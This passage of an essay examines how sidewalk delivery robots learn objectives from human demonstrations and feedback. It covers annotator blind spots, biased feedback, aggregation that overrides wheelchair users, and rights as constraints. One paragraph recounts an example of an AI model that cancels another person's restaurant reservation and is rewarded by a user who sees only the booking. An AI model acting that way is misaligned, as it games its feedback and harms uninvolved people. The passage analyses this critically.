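These figures don't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the new rewards, but they do show that staying close to a policy is only as safe as the policy itself. A policy that hits someone on a quarter of its trips is a poor reference. After improving by two fifths, the robot still hit someone on about one trip in seven.

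For a sidewalk robot, the obvious reference is how remote human operators drive. If they never pass pedestrians at 4 m/s, a speed objective with this penalty can't make the robot do so. But if they often wait on kerb ramps, the penalty won't stop the robot from doing the same.

### When people are a poor guide

People make random mistakes when they compare paths, but a majority vote corrects most of these fairly easily. If each annotator independently picks the better path 80% of the time, the majority of five is right 94% of the time. Voting doesn't correct mistakes that the annotators share. The annotators for *CHOP* judged each pair of paths from a single camera image, so none of them could have seen a cyclist coming up behind the robot.

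Feedback after the event can be just as misleading. In Dragan's example, a user asks an AI assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant replaces someone else's reservation with the user's, and the user rewards it because they see only the booking. Similarly, a delivery customer might give five stars for a hot meal without knowing that the robot pushed people aside on the way. Dragan says that tracking uncertainty helps when a robot has learned a chance association, but not when people's feedback is consistently biased.

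Demonstrators can be reckless. In one image from the *HALO* experiments, the human driver turned sharply left, possibly into oncoming traffic, while the policy trained on people's answers chose a gentler movement. The driver may have seen something outside the picture, so the turn may not have been reckless. But a robot that assumes its demonstrators are careful will treat every risk they take as acceptable. If an operator in a hurry cuts in front of pedestrians, the robot would learn to place little value on pedestrians' time.

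The designers' model of pedestrians can be wrong too. Chen et al. and Pang et al. both simulated pedestrians with the collision-avoidance planner ORCA, so their robots may have learned to rely on people moving aside.

### Whose wishes?

A delivery affects people who want different things. The customer wants the meal soon, the company wants to keep the cost down, and the passer-by never agreed to take part. Learning methods have to combine their wishes, and the Bradley–Terry model does so by giving every choice equal weight.

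Suppose 100 people compare a brisk pass with a slower, wider one. Ninety can step aside easily and choose the brisk pass because it clears the sidewalk sooner. Ten use wheelchairs or white canes and choose the wide one. The model gives the brisk pass a reward 2.2 points higher, and a robot that maximises this reward passes everyone briskly, including the ten. The comparisons record how many people preferred each option but not how much it mattered. Fang and colleagues describe their vision-language model as a stand-in for the average person. This raises the same concern, because a path that suits the average person may not leave room for a wheelchair.

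Lichtenberg reports that MJ Burk Chun, co-founder of Serve Robotics, told a conference, "Robots don't have rights to be on sidewalks, people do." Chun also said that more people will walk next to a robot than will ever get a delivery from one.

These two statements point to different objectives. If the number of people is what matters, the robot should add up everyone's gains and losses. Suppose a faster route saves the customer 60 seconds. If it delays 20 passers-by by five seconds each, the total loss is 100 seconds and the robot should take the slower route. If it leaves one wheelchair user in the road for 40 seconds and delays nobody else, the total loss is only 40 seconds and the robot should take the faster route. But if people have a right to the sidewalk, that right is a constraint, and the robot may not take the route that leaves the wheelchair user in the road, however much time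 it saves.

Disabled pedestrians have mostly complained about such cases. The robots that Emily Ackerman and Emily Green, the wheelchair users, met at kerb ramps were Starship's, not Serve's, so these encounters don't show that Serve has broken its principle. But they do show that the principle would have to cover a robot waiting on the only ramp, which can happen even when the company running it sincerely believes that people come first.

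*How robots and humans can safely share public spaces*, an opinion article from the World Economic Forum, argues that robots should not place extra burdens on disabled people and that communities need a real say in how robots operate. It also argues that robots shouldn't always have to give way, since one might be carrying emergency medical supplies or guiding a blind person. It acknowledges that a company could abuse such exceptions by programming its robots to exaggerate their priority.

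Companies can also learn what customers want more easily than what passers-by want. Customers can rate each delivery, and the company's accounts show how much each one cost, but passers-by have to work out whom to call. A company that trained its robots on the feedback it already had would mostly teach them what customers want. To learn what passers-by want, it would have to ask people who never order from it, including those who avoid a street because of the robots and so never appear in its recordings.
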